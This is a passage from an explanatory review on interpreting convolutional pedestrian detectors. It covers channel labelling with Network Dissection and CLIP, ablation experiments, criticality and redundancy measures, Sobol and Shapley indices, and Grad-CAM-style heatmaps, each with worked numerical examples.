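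The gain is weak evidence that the channels represent body parts. Self-attention, which receives no information about parts, achieved 6.5 of the 8.2 points. The remaining 1.7 points correspond to about a dozen of the 733 heavily hidden pedestrians, and the paper gives only one result per design. Part information did more for pedestrians in plain view, whom the self-attention version missed much more often than the original detector did. But that information came from the separate pose network, so it could help whether or not the detector's own channels correspond to parts. The researchers also trained the new detectors with the weighting in place, which may have changed what the channels respond to.

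Zhang and colleagues check the interpretation more directly by looking at the weights of a foot channel and an upper-body channel for six people in one photograph. When the feet are hidden, the foot channel ranks lower among the 512 channels and the upper-body channel ranks higher, as we would expect if the interpretation is right. Repeating this for all the channels on the whole validation set would be a much better test than the miss rates.

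### Network Dissection

A score that ignores shared zeros already existed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare every channel with a large collection of photographs in which people have labelled the pixels by object, part, material and texture, with colours labelled automatically. They first run the network on all the photographs and find the threshold that only 0.5% of a channel's values exceed. Then they enlarge each of its feature maps to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold. If *M* is the marked area in a photograph and *L* is the area labelled with some concept, the score is

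IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

where both sums run over the photographs with labels of the same category (all those with labelled parts, for example). This is the intersection over union that engineers use to judge boxes, applied to irregular areas and to many photographs at once. Each channel receives the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The highest possible score is often low, so that threshold is less lenient than it seems. Suppose legs fill 5% of the pixels and a channel's marked area fills 0.5%. Even if every marked pixel lies on a leg, the score is only 0.5/5 = 0.1. The channel passes 0.04 once about 42% of its marked area lies on legs, compared with 5% if the marks fell at random. The label is therefore informative, but more than half of the channel's strongest activity may lie outside the legs, and the marks may cover only 4% of the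 leg pixels.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted, using channels that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a scene classifier, these were 194 of the 256 channels. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in that layer and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few suitable words for simple patterns.

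Another experiment tested whether single channels match more concepts than mixtures of channels do. The researchers used a rotation to replace the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. For two channels *a* and *b*, one such rotation gives (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the network's answers can stay exactly the same. Yet the number of different concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%.

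The original channels therefore match human concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do, which justifies studying them one at a time. But the experiment also shows that two networks can behave identically while one has five times as many nameable concepts as the other. A pedestrian detector might therefore still use information about legs even if no leg channel is found in it.

### Labels from other networks

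Network Dissection needs laboriously labelled photographs and can't find a concept that nobody labelled. More recent methods take their labels from other networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), and gives pictures vectors similar to those of phrases that describe them.

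For each channel, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly (30 are enough in the ImageNet experiments), crops them to the relevant region and averages their CLIP vectors. It then measures the similarity between this average and the vector of each candidate phrase, and subtracts the average's similarity to an empty phrase. The phrase with the highest score becomes the label. If none fits better than the empty phrase, the channel stays unlabelled for a person to inspect.

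Dreyer and colleagues used this to audit how a ResNet-50 classifier recognises an ox. They found channels for curved horns and rough fur, but also channels for palm trees, carts and Indian people, and they estimated that these contributed to the "ox" score too. They then examined 26 more classes. In every one, some of the relevant channels matched the background or another irrelevant cue, such as snow for "shovel".

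They also tested how the extra channels affected the output, using generated pictures that contained the suspicious cues but no ox. When the pictures contained only a palm tree, a cart or a person, a real photograph of an ox got a higher "ox" score in over 98% of random pairs. With all three cues together, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. So the cues matter in combination, though none could pass for an ox alone, and the labels and estimated contributions would not have revealed this.

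For pedestrian detectors, an audit of this kind could search for channels that match "zebra crossing" or "kerb" without anyone labelling those things first. But it would have CLIP's blind spots, and it would describe each channel by a few extreme examples. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) notes, for a different labelling method, that a channel may respond reliably to the thing it is named after and also to many other things. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to refine labels step by step, but when a channel responds to several things, the method may explore only one of them.

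### Channels that respond to several things

Researchers call such channels polysemantic. Bau and colleagues show one that responds to horses and dogs, which might count as a single broad concept, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, which are harder to group. Their method keeps only the top label, so it would label a channel that responded to both legs and bollards as only one of the two. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes methods that allow compound labels, such as "cat OR dog" or a weighted sum of the two. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) separates a channel's meanings by tracing which parts of the network produce each one.

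How common mixed channels are depends on how different two things must be to count as separate. Dreyer and colleagues split each channel's examples into two groups and measure how much the groups' CLIP vectors differ in direction. By this measure, narrow networks such as ResNet-18 tend to have more mixed channels than wide ones. A plausible reason is that a network with more features to represent than channels has to combine several features in one channel.

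Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a stricter index. They cluster the 50 image patches that activate a channel most. The index is the product of three scores, which measure how well the clusters separate, how closely they follow the class labels, and how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. In ResNet-50, the index was considerably higher in the last group of layers than in the one before.

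But the index has two weaknesses. Gupta and Kumar calibrate the separation score against the same patches after randomly rotating their vectors. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so the clusters should be exactly as distinct afterwards, and the comparison can't show whether they are more distinct than chance would produce. The class score is also ambiguous, because a channel that responds only to legs could produce one cluster of dog legs and another of horse legs, and score as if it had two meanings. Later layers tend to follow the classes more closely, which may explain part of the increase with depth.

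In their other test, which does not rely on the index alone, they pasted patches into an image. A channel's activation rose more when the patch matched one of the channel's clusters than when it was random or mismatched. So mixed channels clearly exist, but there is no reliable figure for what share of the channels in a pedestrian detector are mixed.

### Concepts spread over many channels

A layer can also represent a concept without having a separate channel for it. Suppose one channel outputs 5 on both legs and lamp posts, and another outputs 5 on lamp posts only. Neither is a good leg detector, but subtracting the second from the first gives 5 on legs and 0 on lamp posts. Network Dissection would not detect this combination because it scores channels one at a time.

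Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, looks for such combinations in Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, and in two image classifiers. The method learns one weight per channel and predicts at each position whether a concept is present:

prediction = σ( *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b* )

Here the *a*'s are the channels' values at that position, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only the *w*'s and *b*, not the network under study, and uses photographs in which legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes are marked.

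An earlier version of the method, Net2Vec, had reported overlap scores below 0.05 for parts of objects. Schwalbe points out that predicting "yes" for every pixel can reach such a score, just as the channel that was active everywhere scored 0.04 in the example of the feet. After changes to the training procedure, the predictions followed the actual body parts and were considerably better for Mask R-CNN than for the two smaller classifiers. Schwalbe also compared people at different distances from the camera and found that mostly the same weights worked at every distance. This matters for vehicles, which have to detect people while they are still far away.

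Body parts can thus be read from combinations of channels in at least one large detector. This doesn't show that the information is spread across many channels, because a learned combination might put nearly all its weight on one. Dreyer and colleagues provide better evidence of such spread, having found over a hundred channels related to dogs in one ResNet. Some of these may be near copies, but many probably represent different details, because ImageNet's classes include over a hundred dog breeds. Dreyer and colleagues also note that channels with similar labels may have different functions.

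The same paper gives a practical example, a VGG-16 classifier for skin cancer that relied on rulers, plasters and reddish skin. The researchers removed the 40 channels, out of 512 in one late layer, whose labels matched such cues. The classifier remained highly sensitive to the cues, and tinting the images red still reduced accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. The remaining channels evidently carried much of the same information, even though their labels didn't match the cues.

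### From location to use

If a channel is active on legs more often than expected by chance, it carries information about legs. Knowing its value at a position changes the probability that a leg is there, even if the channel also responds to bollards. But the information may come from something that accompanies legs, such as a shadow on the pavement, or from another part of the image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each cell depends on a square of 196×196 pixels, so a high value at the feet of a pedestrian 100 pixels tall could partly reflect the head.

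Labelled photographs can help with some of these doubts, for example by including shadows without people, but they can't show that the detector's output depends on the channel. In Schwalbe's method, the learned weights belong to the researcher's predictor and not to the detector, so the predictor may find legs in a combination of channels that the detector's later layers never use. In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot found a similar mismatch with heatmaps in drone footage. The heatmaps were strongest on the legs, but masking the upper half of the body reduced the detector's average precision from 86.5% to 35.3%, while masking the lower half reduced it only to 68.4%.

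*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, illustrates a stricter standard with a neuron for the word "blue". The neuron is active when the word appears and nearly inactive otherwise, and changing its value moves the output towards or away from blue things. For a leg channel, labelled photographs are enough to test the first two conditions. Testing the third requires changing the channel's value and checking whether the boxes change.

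## Switching feature maps off and measuring the output

Researchers can test whether a detector's boxes depend on a channel by switching the channel off and running the rest of the network unchanged. They call this ablation, after the neuroscience practice of damaging part of a brain to learn what it does. The results can be hard to interpret because a network can often work without any one channel when others carry the same information.

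### How ablation works

An ablation experiment needs a trained network and a set of labelled images. Researchers first run the network normally on the images and record its outputs. They then run it again on the same images, but set every value in one channel's feature map to zero before passing the maps to the next layer. They don't retrain the network, so any change in the output comes from the zeroed values. They repeat the second run for each channel they want to test.

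Suppose a later layer calculates a person's score as

score = head + 2 × legs − bollard

and the three channels output 3, 4 and 1 for a pedestrian. The score is 10. It falls to 2 without the leg channel and rises to 11 without the bollard channel, so ablation can also reveal channels that count against the right answer. In a real network many layers lie between the channel and the score, and researchers have to measure the effect because they can't read it off the weights.

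One way to switch a channel off is to set its filter's weights and bias to zero, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. The bias is a constant that the layer adds to every cell. This method doesn't always produce a map of zeros, because many networks follow each convolution with a normalisation step. In its simplest form, that step subtracts the channel's average value in training and divides by its spread. If the average was 6 and the spread 2, a zero becomes −3, an unusually low value for the channel.

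Researchers also have to decide what to record. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists five measures for an image classifier, including the raw score of the correct class, its lead over the strongest competitor, and the share of images for which the answer changes. These measures can disagree. If the correct class's score falls from 8 to 6 while the runner-up's rises from 5 to 5.5, the lead shrinks from 3 to 0.5 but the answer stays the same. Similarly, in a detector with a cut-off of 0.5, a box whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.55 still counts as a detection. A count of missed pedestrians would therefore not reveal that switching off a channel brings the detector close to missing many of them.

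### The replacement value

Researchers usually switch a channel off by replacing its values with zero, but they can also use its average over many images or its values from another image. The choice can change the result. Suppose a person's score is 3 + *a*, where *a* is the value of one channel, and the detector needs a score of at least 5. The channel outputs 5 for this person and 3 on average. Replacing its value with zero lowers the score from 8 to 3, so the detector misses the person, but replacing it with the average lowers the score only to 6, which is still enough for a detection.

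| Replacement for *a* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (*a* = 5) | 8 | found |
| Zero | 3 | missed |
| Average (3) | 6 | found |
| Another image where *a* = 1 | 4 | missed |
| Another image where *a* = 4 | 7 | found |

Setting a channel to zero shows how the detector behaves when the channel never responds. Replacing the channel with its average shows how much the detector relies on how the channel's response to this image differs from its typical response. Values from another image are realistic for the channel itself, but they may contradict the other channels, for instance by indicating legs where the other maps indicate sky.

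*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compares these three replacements and a fourth, new one in language models and vision transformers. Using values from other inputs usually did the most damage, while any of the methods could do the least, depending on the model and the conditions. The order may differ in convolutional networks, but the comparison suggests that the measured damage depends on the replacement value as well as the channel.

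Zero may not be a neutral value for a switched-off channel. For each channel in the last layer of several classifiers, *What is Missing?* (2026) compares images containing the patch that activates the channel least with images containing random patches. The channel's activation differed significantly between the two sets for all 512 channels in VGG-19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. The paper concludes that most channels also encode the absence of something. If a channel's activation drops whenever a car is in view, setting it to zero may affect later layers as adding a car would. A significant difference can still be small, so these counts don't show how badly zero distorts a typical experiment.

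The problem resembles the one with masks, since later layers receive a combination of values that rarely or never occurred in training. A similar remedy is to repeat the experiment with several replacement values and trust the effects that persist.

### Do selective channels matter?

The search for leg channels assumes that a channel with a clear preference is important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption in image classifiers. They measured how strongly each channel prefers one class:

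selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the channel's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *r* is its average on all the other classes. A channel that averages 4 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. Selectivity ranges from 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a channel that responds to just one.

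Morcos and colleagues then switched off feature maps and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the maps' selectivity. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation was −0.428, so the more selective maps tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and might even harm performance. DeepMind (2018), where they did the work, took the results to imply that individual neurons may matter much less than they first appear.

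Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a specialised channel. They took an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place and switched off a channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". With 200 test images per class, those two drops amount to 76 fewer correct answers, about half of the net loss over all 73,000 images. Switching off another channel, which responds to waterfalls, reduced accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

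More than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer also lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when ablated alone. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because one of them will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by repeating the experiment with random mixtures of the channels, produced by a rotation as in Network Dissection. Removing a mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing an original channel, so the specialisation isn't just an effect of choosing the largest drop.

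They also removed channels in groups. For each class, they built the group one channel at a time, each time adding the channel whose removal most reduced the network's remaining performance on that class. Removing five channels lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. This comparison favours the chosen channels because they were selected for the damage their removal caused. They don't report testing the chosen groups on fresh images, which would have removed part of that advantage. But selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

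Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the class each channel affected most. They also used the overlap between a channel and labelled concepts to predict which class would suffer most from its removal. A predictor trained on three copies of the network named the right class for 38.67% of the channels in two other copies. Guessing among 365 classes would succeed far less often, so a label like "bed" is informative about a channel's effect, although the predictor was wrong for most channels.

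In later work, *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that ablating a trained network can't show whether it needed to learn selective channels, so they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that these networks didn't need to learn selectivity and sometimes did better without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. These findings are useful for designing networks, but testing a detector that is already in a car requires knowing which channels it uses, which ablation measures.

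The dispute also applies to pedestrian detection, where people with hidden legs correspond to the youth hostels. In the earlier example of 1,000 pedestrians, the detector finds only 10 of the 40 whose legs are hidden. If ablating a head channel makes it lose exactly those 10, the overall score falls from 96% to 95%. An analyst who looked only at the total would call the channel unimportant, even though the detector finds no one with hidden legs without it.

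### Single points of failure

Safety engineers have their own reason for ablating channels. Standards for vehicle software expect developers to identify any component whose failure alone could cause an accident. Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, applied this idea to convolutional networks by setting one filter's weights to zero at a time. They score the result for each image as follows, where *q* is the confidence in the winning wrong class and τ is a threshold that the analyst chooses:

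| After the ablation | Criticality |
|---|---|
| The correct class still wins, but its confidence has fallen by τ or more | the fall in confidence |
| A wrong class wins, with *q* below 0.5 | 1 / (1 − *q*) |
| A wrong class wins, with *q* of 0.5 or more | 2 |
| Anything else | 0 |

If confidence in the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the network still chooses that class, the criticality is 0.3. If it falls to 0.3 and the network chooses a wrong class with confidence 0.4, the criticality is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The first condition in the printed formula requires only a fall in confidence, so it would also cover the second case and give 0.6. The paper's explanation makes clear that a wrong answer should score above 1, and the table follows that reading.

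Diviš and Hrúz set the threshold τ to zero to capture every effect. They also recorded filters whose removal raised the confidence, which they call anti-critical. They write that the threshold for a real vehicle should be justified by a hazard analysis. But the score treats all wrong answers alike, so mistaking a bicycle for a motorcycle counts the same as mistaking it for open road.

They tested four classifiers on two classes, "street sign" and "mountain bike", with 150 images of each. Larger networks require many more runs. VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so 300 images require about 1.3 million runs.

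Two of the classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50V2, had low criticality throughout, and their accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed any of the 20 most critical filters. In the other two, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, removing a single filter could change the answer. The 20 most critical filters in each of these networks were all in projection layers, which compress many channels into a few. In VGG16, the top 20 were spread over all five blocks.

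Part of this contrast may reflect layer width. MobileNetV2's first projection layer has 16 channels and VGG16's narrowest layer has 64, so removing one filter takes away a much larger share of the information in MobileNetV2. The replacement values may differ too. In the standard version of MobileNetV2, a normalisation step follows each projection layer, and nothing afterwards sets negative values to zero. A filter with zero weights may therefore pass on an extreme value, as in the −3 example. Repeating the test with average values as replacements would show how much of the criticality comes from these extreme values.

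Diviš and Hrúz used only images that the network classified correctly with confidence above 0.8, which also limits the findings. A filter that matters mainly for difficult cases, such as a bicycle half hidden by a van, could look unimportant in this test. The finding that VGG16 is stable applies only to removing one filter at a time. The paper describes the removal as gradual, but accuracy rises along the list from the most critical filter to the least, which would make little sense unless the researchers restored each filter before removing the next.

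In *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2022) extended the method to several detectors. They collected statistics for each neuron on the validation images of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Removing one neuron could significantly improve or worsen both the classes and the positions of the predicted boxes, so single channels can matter in detectors as well as in classifiers. To use this as evidence about a learned weakness, researchers would also need to know which objects each removal affects and whether those objects have anything in common.

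### Hardware faults and learned weaknesses

Several of the remedies Diviš and Hrúz suggest protect the network against faults. One is to store the weights of critical filters in two places in memory and compare the copies, which does nothing about a learned weakness.

*HarDNN* illustrates the difference. In that paper, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) estimate how likely a brief hardware error in each feature map is to corrupt a classifier's output:

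vulnerability = P(error arises in the map) × P(error reaches the output)

A feature map's vulnerability is the probability that an error occurs in it multiplied by the probability that the error reaches the output. The first probability is assumed to be proportional to the amount of arithmetic the map requires. The second is estimated by injecting errors into the map and either counting wrong answers or measuring the change in the network's loss, the quantity that training minimises. Measuring the loss takes far fewer injections because wrong answers are rare. Suppose one map requires 2% of the arithmetic and 5% of its errors reach the output, while another requires 0.5% and 10% of its errors reach the output. The first map is twice as vulnerable (0.001 against 0.0005), although an error in the second is more likely to do harm.

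On average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues propose computing the most vulnerable maps twice and raising an alarm if the two copies differ. They report that this made SqueezeNet ten times as resilient for 30% more computation.

Such a ranking measures something different from ablation. Ablation would rank a channel that is almost always zero as unimportant, because setting it to zero barely changes the output. Error injection might rank the same channel near the top, because a memory error that turns one of its cells into 10,000 could swamp every other channel. Duplication doesn't detect a learned weakness either. If a car hides a pedestrian's legs, both copies of the leg channel respond weakly, so comparing them reveals no error.

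### When two channels carry the same information

Ablating channels one at a time can miss a dependence completely. Suppose a detector's score for a person is the larger of two channel values,

score = max(*a*, *b*)

and both channels output 1. Without *a*, the score is max(0, 1) = 1. Without *b*, it is also 1. Without both, it is 0 and the person goes undetected. An analyst who tests each channel separately would conclude that neither matters, although the detection depends entirely on the pair.

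A network may well learn this kind of redundancy, which may explain why removing 40 channels did not fix the skin-cancer classifier of Dreyer and colleagues. Redundancy also complicates the dispute about selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes one group that confirmed that selective units matter no more than others when removed one at a time, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many units together.

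How informative a channel is by itself differs from how much the network depends on it. *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators* (2026) draws this distinction for a network that detects faults in a particle accelerator's power supply from 14 electrical signals. One statistic measures whether a signal by itself distinguishes faulty from normal operation. Setting the signal to zero measures whether the network can compensate for its loss with the other 13. These signals are inputs, but the same distinction applies to feature maps inside a network.

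Training affects how redundant the channels are. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of the channels at each training step, so the network could not depend on any one of them. Ablating a single channel then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and far fewer channels matched a nameable concept. Batch normalisation, a common form of the normalisation step described above, also reduced the damage. The output of a detector trained with either technique may therefore change little when a single channel is ablated, even if the detector relies heavily on legs.

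There are too many groups of channels to test each one, as can be done with single channels. VGG16's 4,224 filters form about 8.9 million pairs, and each pair would need a separate run for every image.

### Sobol indices and Shapley values

Global sensitivity analysis can detect the joint effect in the max(*a*, *b*) example. If each channel is independently 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, the score has a variance of 3/16, and each channel alone accounts for 1/3 of that variance. This share is called the first-order Sobol index. The arithmetic is the same as for the head and the legs in the first section.

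The total Sobol index also includes every interaction in which the channel takes part. To find it, the analyst works out how much variance remains, on average, when everything except *a* is known:

total index of *a* = E[ Var(score | *b*) ] / Var(score)

If *b* is 1, the score is 1 regardless of *a*, so the remaining variance is 0. If *b* is 0, the score equals *a*, which has a variance of 1/4. The average of these two variances is 1/8, and dividing it by the score's total variance of 3/16 gives a total index of 2/3. This is higher than the first-order index of 1/3 because *a* and *b* interact, which the single ablations missed.

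These indices assume that the factors vary independently, but redundant channels vary together. Suppose *a* and *b* are exact copies, both 1 in half of the images and both 0 in the rest. Either one now determines the score, so each has a first-order index of 1. But once either is known, the other explains no further variance, so each has a total index of 0.

Shapley values handle this case better. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The analyst adds the factors one at a time, records how much more of the variance each one explains, and averages over all possible orders. With independent channels, *a* explains 1/3 of the variance if it comes first and 2/3 if it comes second, an average of 1/2. With copies, it explains all of the variance if it comes first and none if it comes second, which also averages to 1/2.

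| | Independent channels | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one when both are 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order index of each | 1/3 | 1 |
| Total index of each | 2/3 | 0 |
| Shapley share of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley shares always add up to the whole variance, but they can credit a channel that later layers ignore. If later layers used only *a* and ignored its copy *b*, each channel would still get 1/2, because *b* predicts the score just as well. Ablation would show that *b* is unused, since removing it would change nothing under any conditions. The two approaches are therefore best used together.

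Computing the shares for every channel is impractical, since even ten channels can be added in 3.6 million different orders. Analysts therefore sample some of the orders or work with a small number of factors. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) use a small number of factors, each a change to the image, such as erasing a rectangle, blurring, rotating or removing the colour. They apply several changes at once and calculate how much of the variance in each activation is due to each change. They use Sobol indices when every change is always applied. When a random switch decides whether to apply each change, the switches make the factors dependent, so they use Shapley values.

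The three networks studied, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, all responded strongly to the removal of colour, in both their activations and their predictions. Removing colour reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 56.3% to 34.0%. Erasing a rectangle, the change most similar to masking a pedestrian's legs, reduced it to 39.7%. The order of the changes had a low first-order index but a high total index, so it mattered mainly in combination with other factors.

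In the most instructive result, flipping a photograph left to right hardly changed AlexNet's accuracy (56.2%) but did change the activations in its feature maps, producing structured patterns of sensitivity. Like Burton and colleagues' experiment, these indices describe only how the image affects the feature maps.

### Redundancy in newer detectors

Ablation studies of recent detectors suggest that redundancy varies greatly with the design. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) tested the detectors DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO, which pass image features through attention layers, where each position gathers information from others. They set a random 5% to 50% of the weights in a given type of attention layer to zero and left the convolutional channels unchanged. They repeated each test with 100 different selections of weights.

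Removing half of the weights from the layers that first process the image features lowered DETR's box placement score by 39 percentage points. Deformable DETR's score fell about half as much, and DINO's fell little. When the researchers damaged one block of layers at a time by 30%, DINO's performance hardly changed. They attribute this to a training rule that spreads information across the blocks.

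DINO starts its search for objects from a set of learned vectors, and setting all of them to zero slightly improved its results. When Hütten and colleagues trained DINO again without these vectors, it classified objects better (86.9% against 85.45%) but placed the boxes slightly worse (81.08% against 81.63%). They conclude that the vectors help early in training and become almost irrelevant later. As with selectivity, a component's effect on a finished network can thus differ from its effect on learning.

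The classification score isn't enough to judge safety because it excludes unmatched detections. It measures only whether the matched boxes have the right class, so a missed pedestrian may not lower it. Averaging the effects of random damage over many selections of weights can also hide a few weights that matter a great deal for one kind of object.

Engineers already use channel rankings to make detectors smaller. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) scores channels by how much they help to distinguish objects, then removes the lowest-scoring ones. According to the paper, a small number of images is enough to estimate the scores. But a small sample may contain hardly any pedestrians with hidden legs, and the channels that detect them could then look dispensable. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which removes channels from an image classifier step by step,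 lets the engineer adjust how the loss of accuracy is distributed across classes, whereas pruning guided only by average accuracy leaves that distribution uncontrolled.

### Testing the leg channels

Ablation could supply part of what was missing from the experiment on CityPersons. Researchers could switch off, all at once, the seven or so channels that Burton and colleagues identified, then count the pedestrians that the network misses. They would need to do the same with many random groups of seven channels from the same layers to see whether the identified channels matter more than others.

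*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) uses a similar control. The paper reconstructs an image from each channel and ranks the channels by how much of the reconstruction falls on a cat's tail. It then removes channels from the top of the ranking, from the bottom and at random. The channels concentrated on the tail had more influence on the classifier's output, and the ranking from a single photograph also worked for other images of the same class. This supports the idea that where a channel's reconstruction is concentrated can indicate the channel's use, at least in that classifier.

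An experimenter would have to count misses separately for people with visible legs and people with hidden legs. If the network relies on the leg channels, removing them should mainly increase misses of people with visible legs, because the channels already have low activation when the legs are hidden. But the test can't distinguish a leg channel from one that responds to the whole person, and a small effect could mean that other channels carry the same information.

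A more direct test uses replacement values from a second image of the same person. The researchers mask a pedestrian's legs, and the network misses her. They then run the masked image again and copy in the seven feature maps from the unmasked image. If the network now detects her, restoring those seven maps was enough to undo the effect of the mask. If it still misses her, the mask also disrupted other maps that detection depends on, and the researchers can copy in more maps until the network detects her.

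## Heatmaps built from feature maps for single detections

A heatmap can show which part of a photograph matters for a detection, while ablation can show only that the detection depends on a channel. Software takes the feature maps from one layer, weights each by its estimated importance for one output, adds them together and lays the result over the photograph. An engineer can then see whether the detection of a pedestrian seems to depend on her legs, her head or the crossing under her feet. Heatmaps are easy to read, but they vary with the layer used and the method of calculating the weights.

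### From feature maps to a heatmap

The best-known method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It starts from a score *y*, such as a classifier's score for "person", and uses a backward pass to find how much *y* would change if each cell of each feature map rose slightly. The weight of channel *k* is the average of these gradients over the *Z* cells of its map *A*ₖ:

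αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, and a function called ReLU turns its negative values into zeros:

*H* = ReLU( Σ αₖ *A*ₖ )

Take two channels whose feature maps have two rows and two columns:

```
            feature map     gradient of y     weight
legs          0   0            0   0
              4   4            2   0            0.5

bollards      4   0           -1   0
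              2   0            0   0           -0.25
```

The weighted sum is 0.5 times the leg map minus 0.25 times the bollard map. ReLU then removes the −1:

```
weighted sum      heatmap
-1     0          0     0
 1.5   2          1.5   2
```

In classifiers whose score is a weighted sum of the channels' average values, the Grad-CAM weights are the network's own weights, apart from a constant factor. In other networks they are a rough approximation. Across 2,510 photographs, *Grad-CAM* reports an average rank correlation of 0.254 between its heatmaps and the effect of masking each patch of the image, and lower correlations for older methods.

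ReLU makes the heatmap follow the object more closely. Without it, the error rate in locating labelled objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But ReLU also removes the evidence against the object, such as the bollard in the top left cell.

### When the gradient is zero

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss a channel that the score depends on. Suppose

score = min(*a*, 1)

and the channel outputs *a* = 2. Raising or lowering *a* slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero and Grad-CAM leaves the channel out of the heatmap. But removing the channel takes the score from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation.

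A detector's confidence also flattens as it approaches 1, but this does less harm because it multiplies every channel's gradient by the same small number, which rescaling the heatmap cancels out. Saturation inside the network does more harm because it can affect one channel and not another.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with a measured change in the output. It enlarges a channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, leaving only the regions where the channel is active. It then runs the network on the result, and the higher the score, the more weight the channel gets. Of three feature maps in one of the paper's examples, the one over an animal's head had the highest Grad-CAM weight, but keeping only the region it covered raised the score least.

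The Score-CAM paper also tested the finished heatmaps on 2,000 photographs by keeping the half of the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and blanking the rest. The classifier's confidence fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The comparison favours Score-CAM because its weights come from much the same operation as the test.

Score-CAM masks pixels without changing the channels, so it can give weight to a channel that later layers ignore. For example, an unused channel gets a high weight if it is active on the legs and the legs are enough to produce a high score. The last step of the calculation also makes every weight positive, so the bollard channel could no longer count as evidence against the person.

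*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) weights each channel by the effect of ablating it. In the example of min(*a*, 1), the channel gets a high weight because the score falls to 0 without it. However, the method still has the problem with redundant channels. In the earlier example of max(*a*, *b*), both weights are zero, so the heatmap is blank. Both methods need a separate run for each channel, which means 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

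### Why detectors need different heatmaps

These methods were designed for classifiers, which give one set of scores for the whole image. A detector outputs many boxes, each with its own position, and an engineer usually wants to understand one of them. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that methods adapted from classifiers mainly explain the class and can't account for where the box is. For example, a heatmap for the class score could look sensible even if the box ends at a pedestrian's waist.

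Non-maximum suppression happens after scoring, so a heatmap of a box's score can't explain why that box was kept and an overlapping one was discarded. If researchers mask part of the image and run the detector again, it may keep a slightly different box, so they need a rule for deciding which new box corresponds to the old one.

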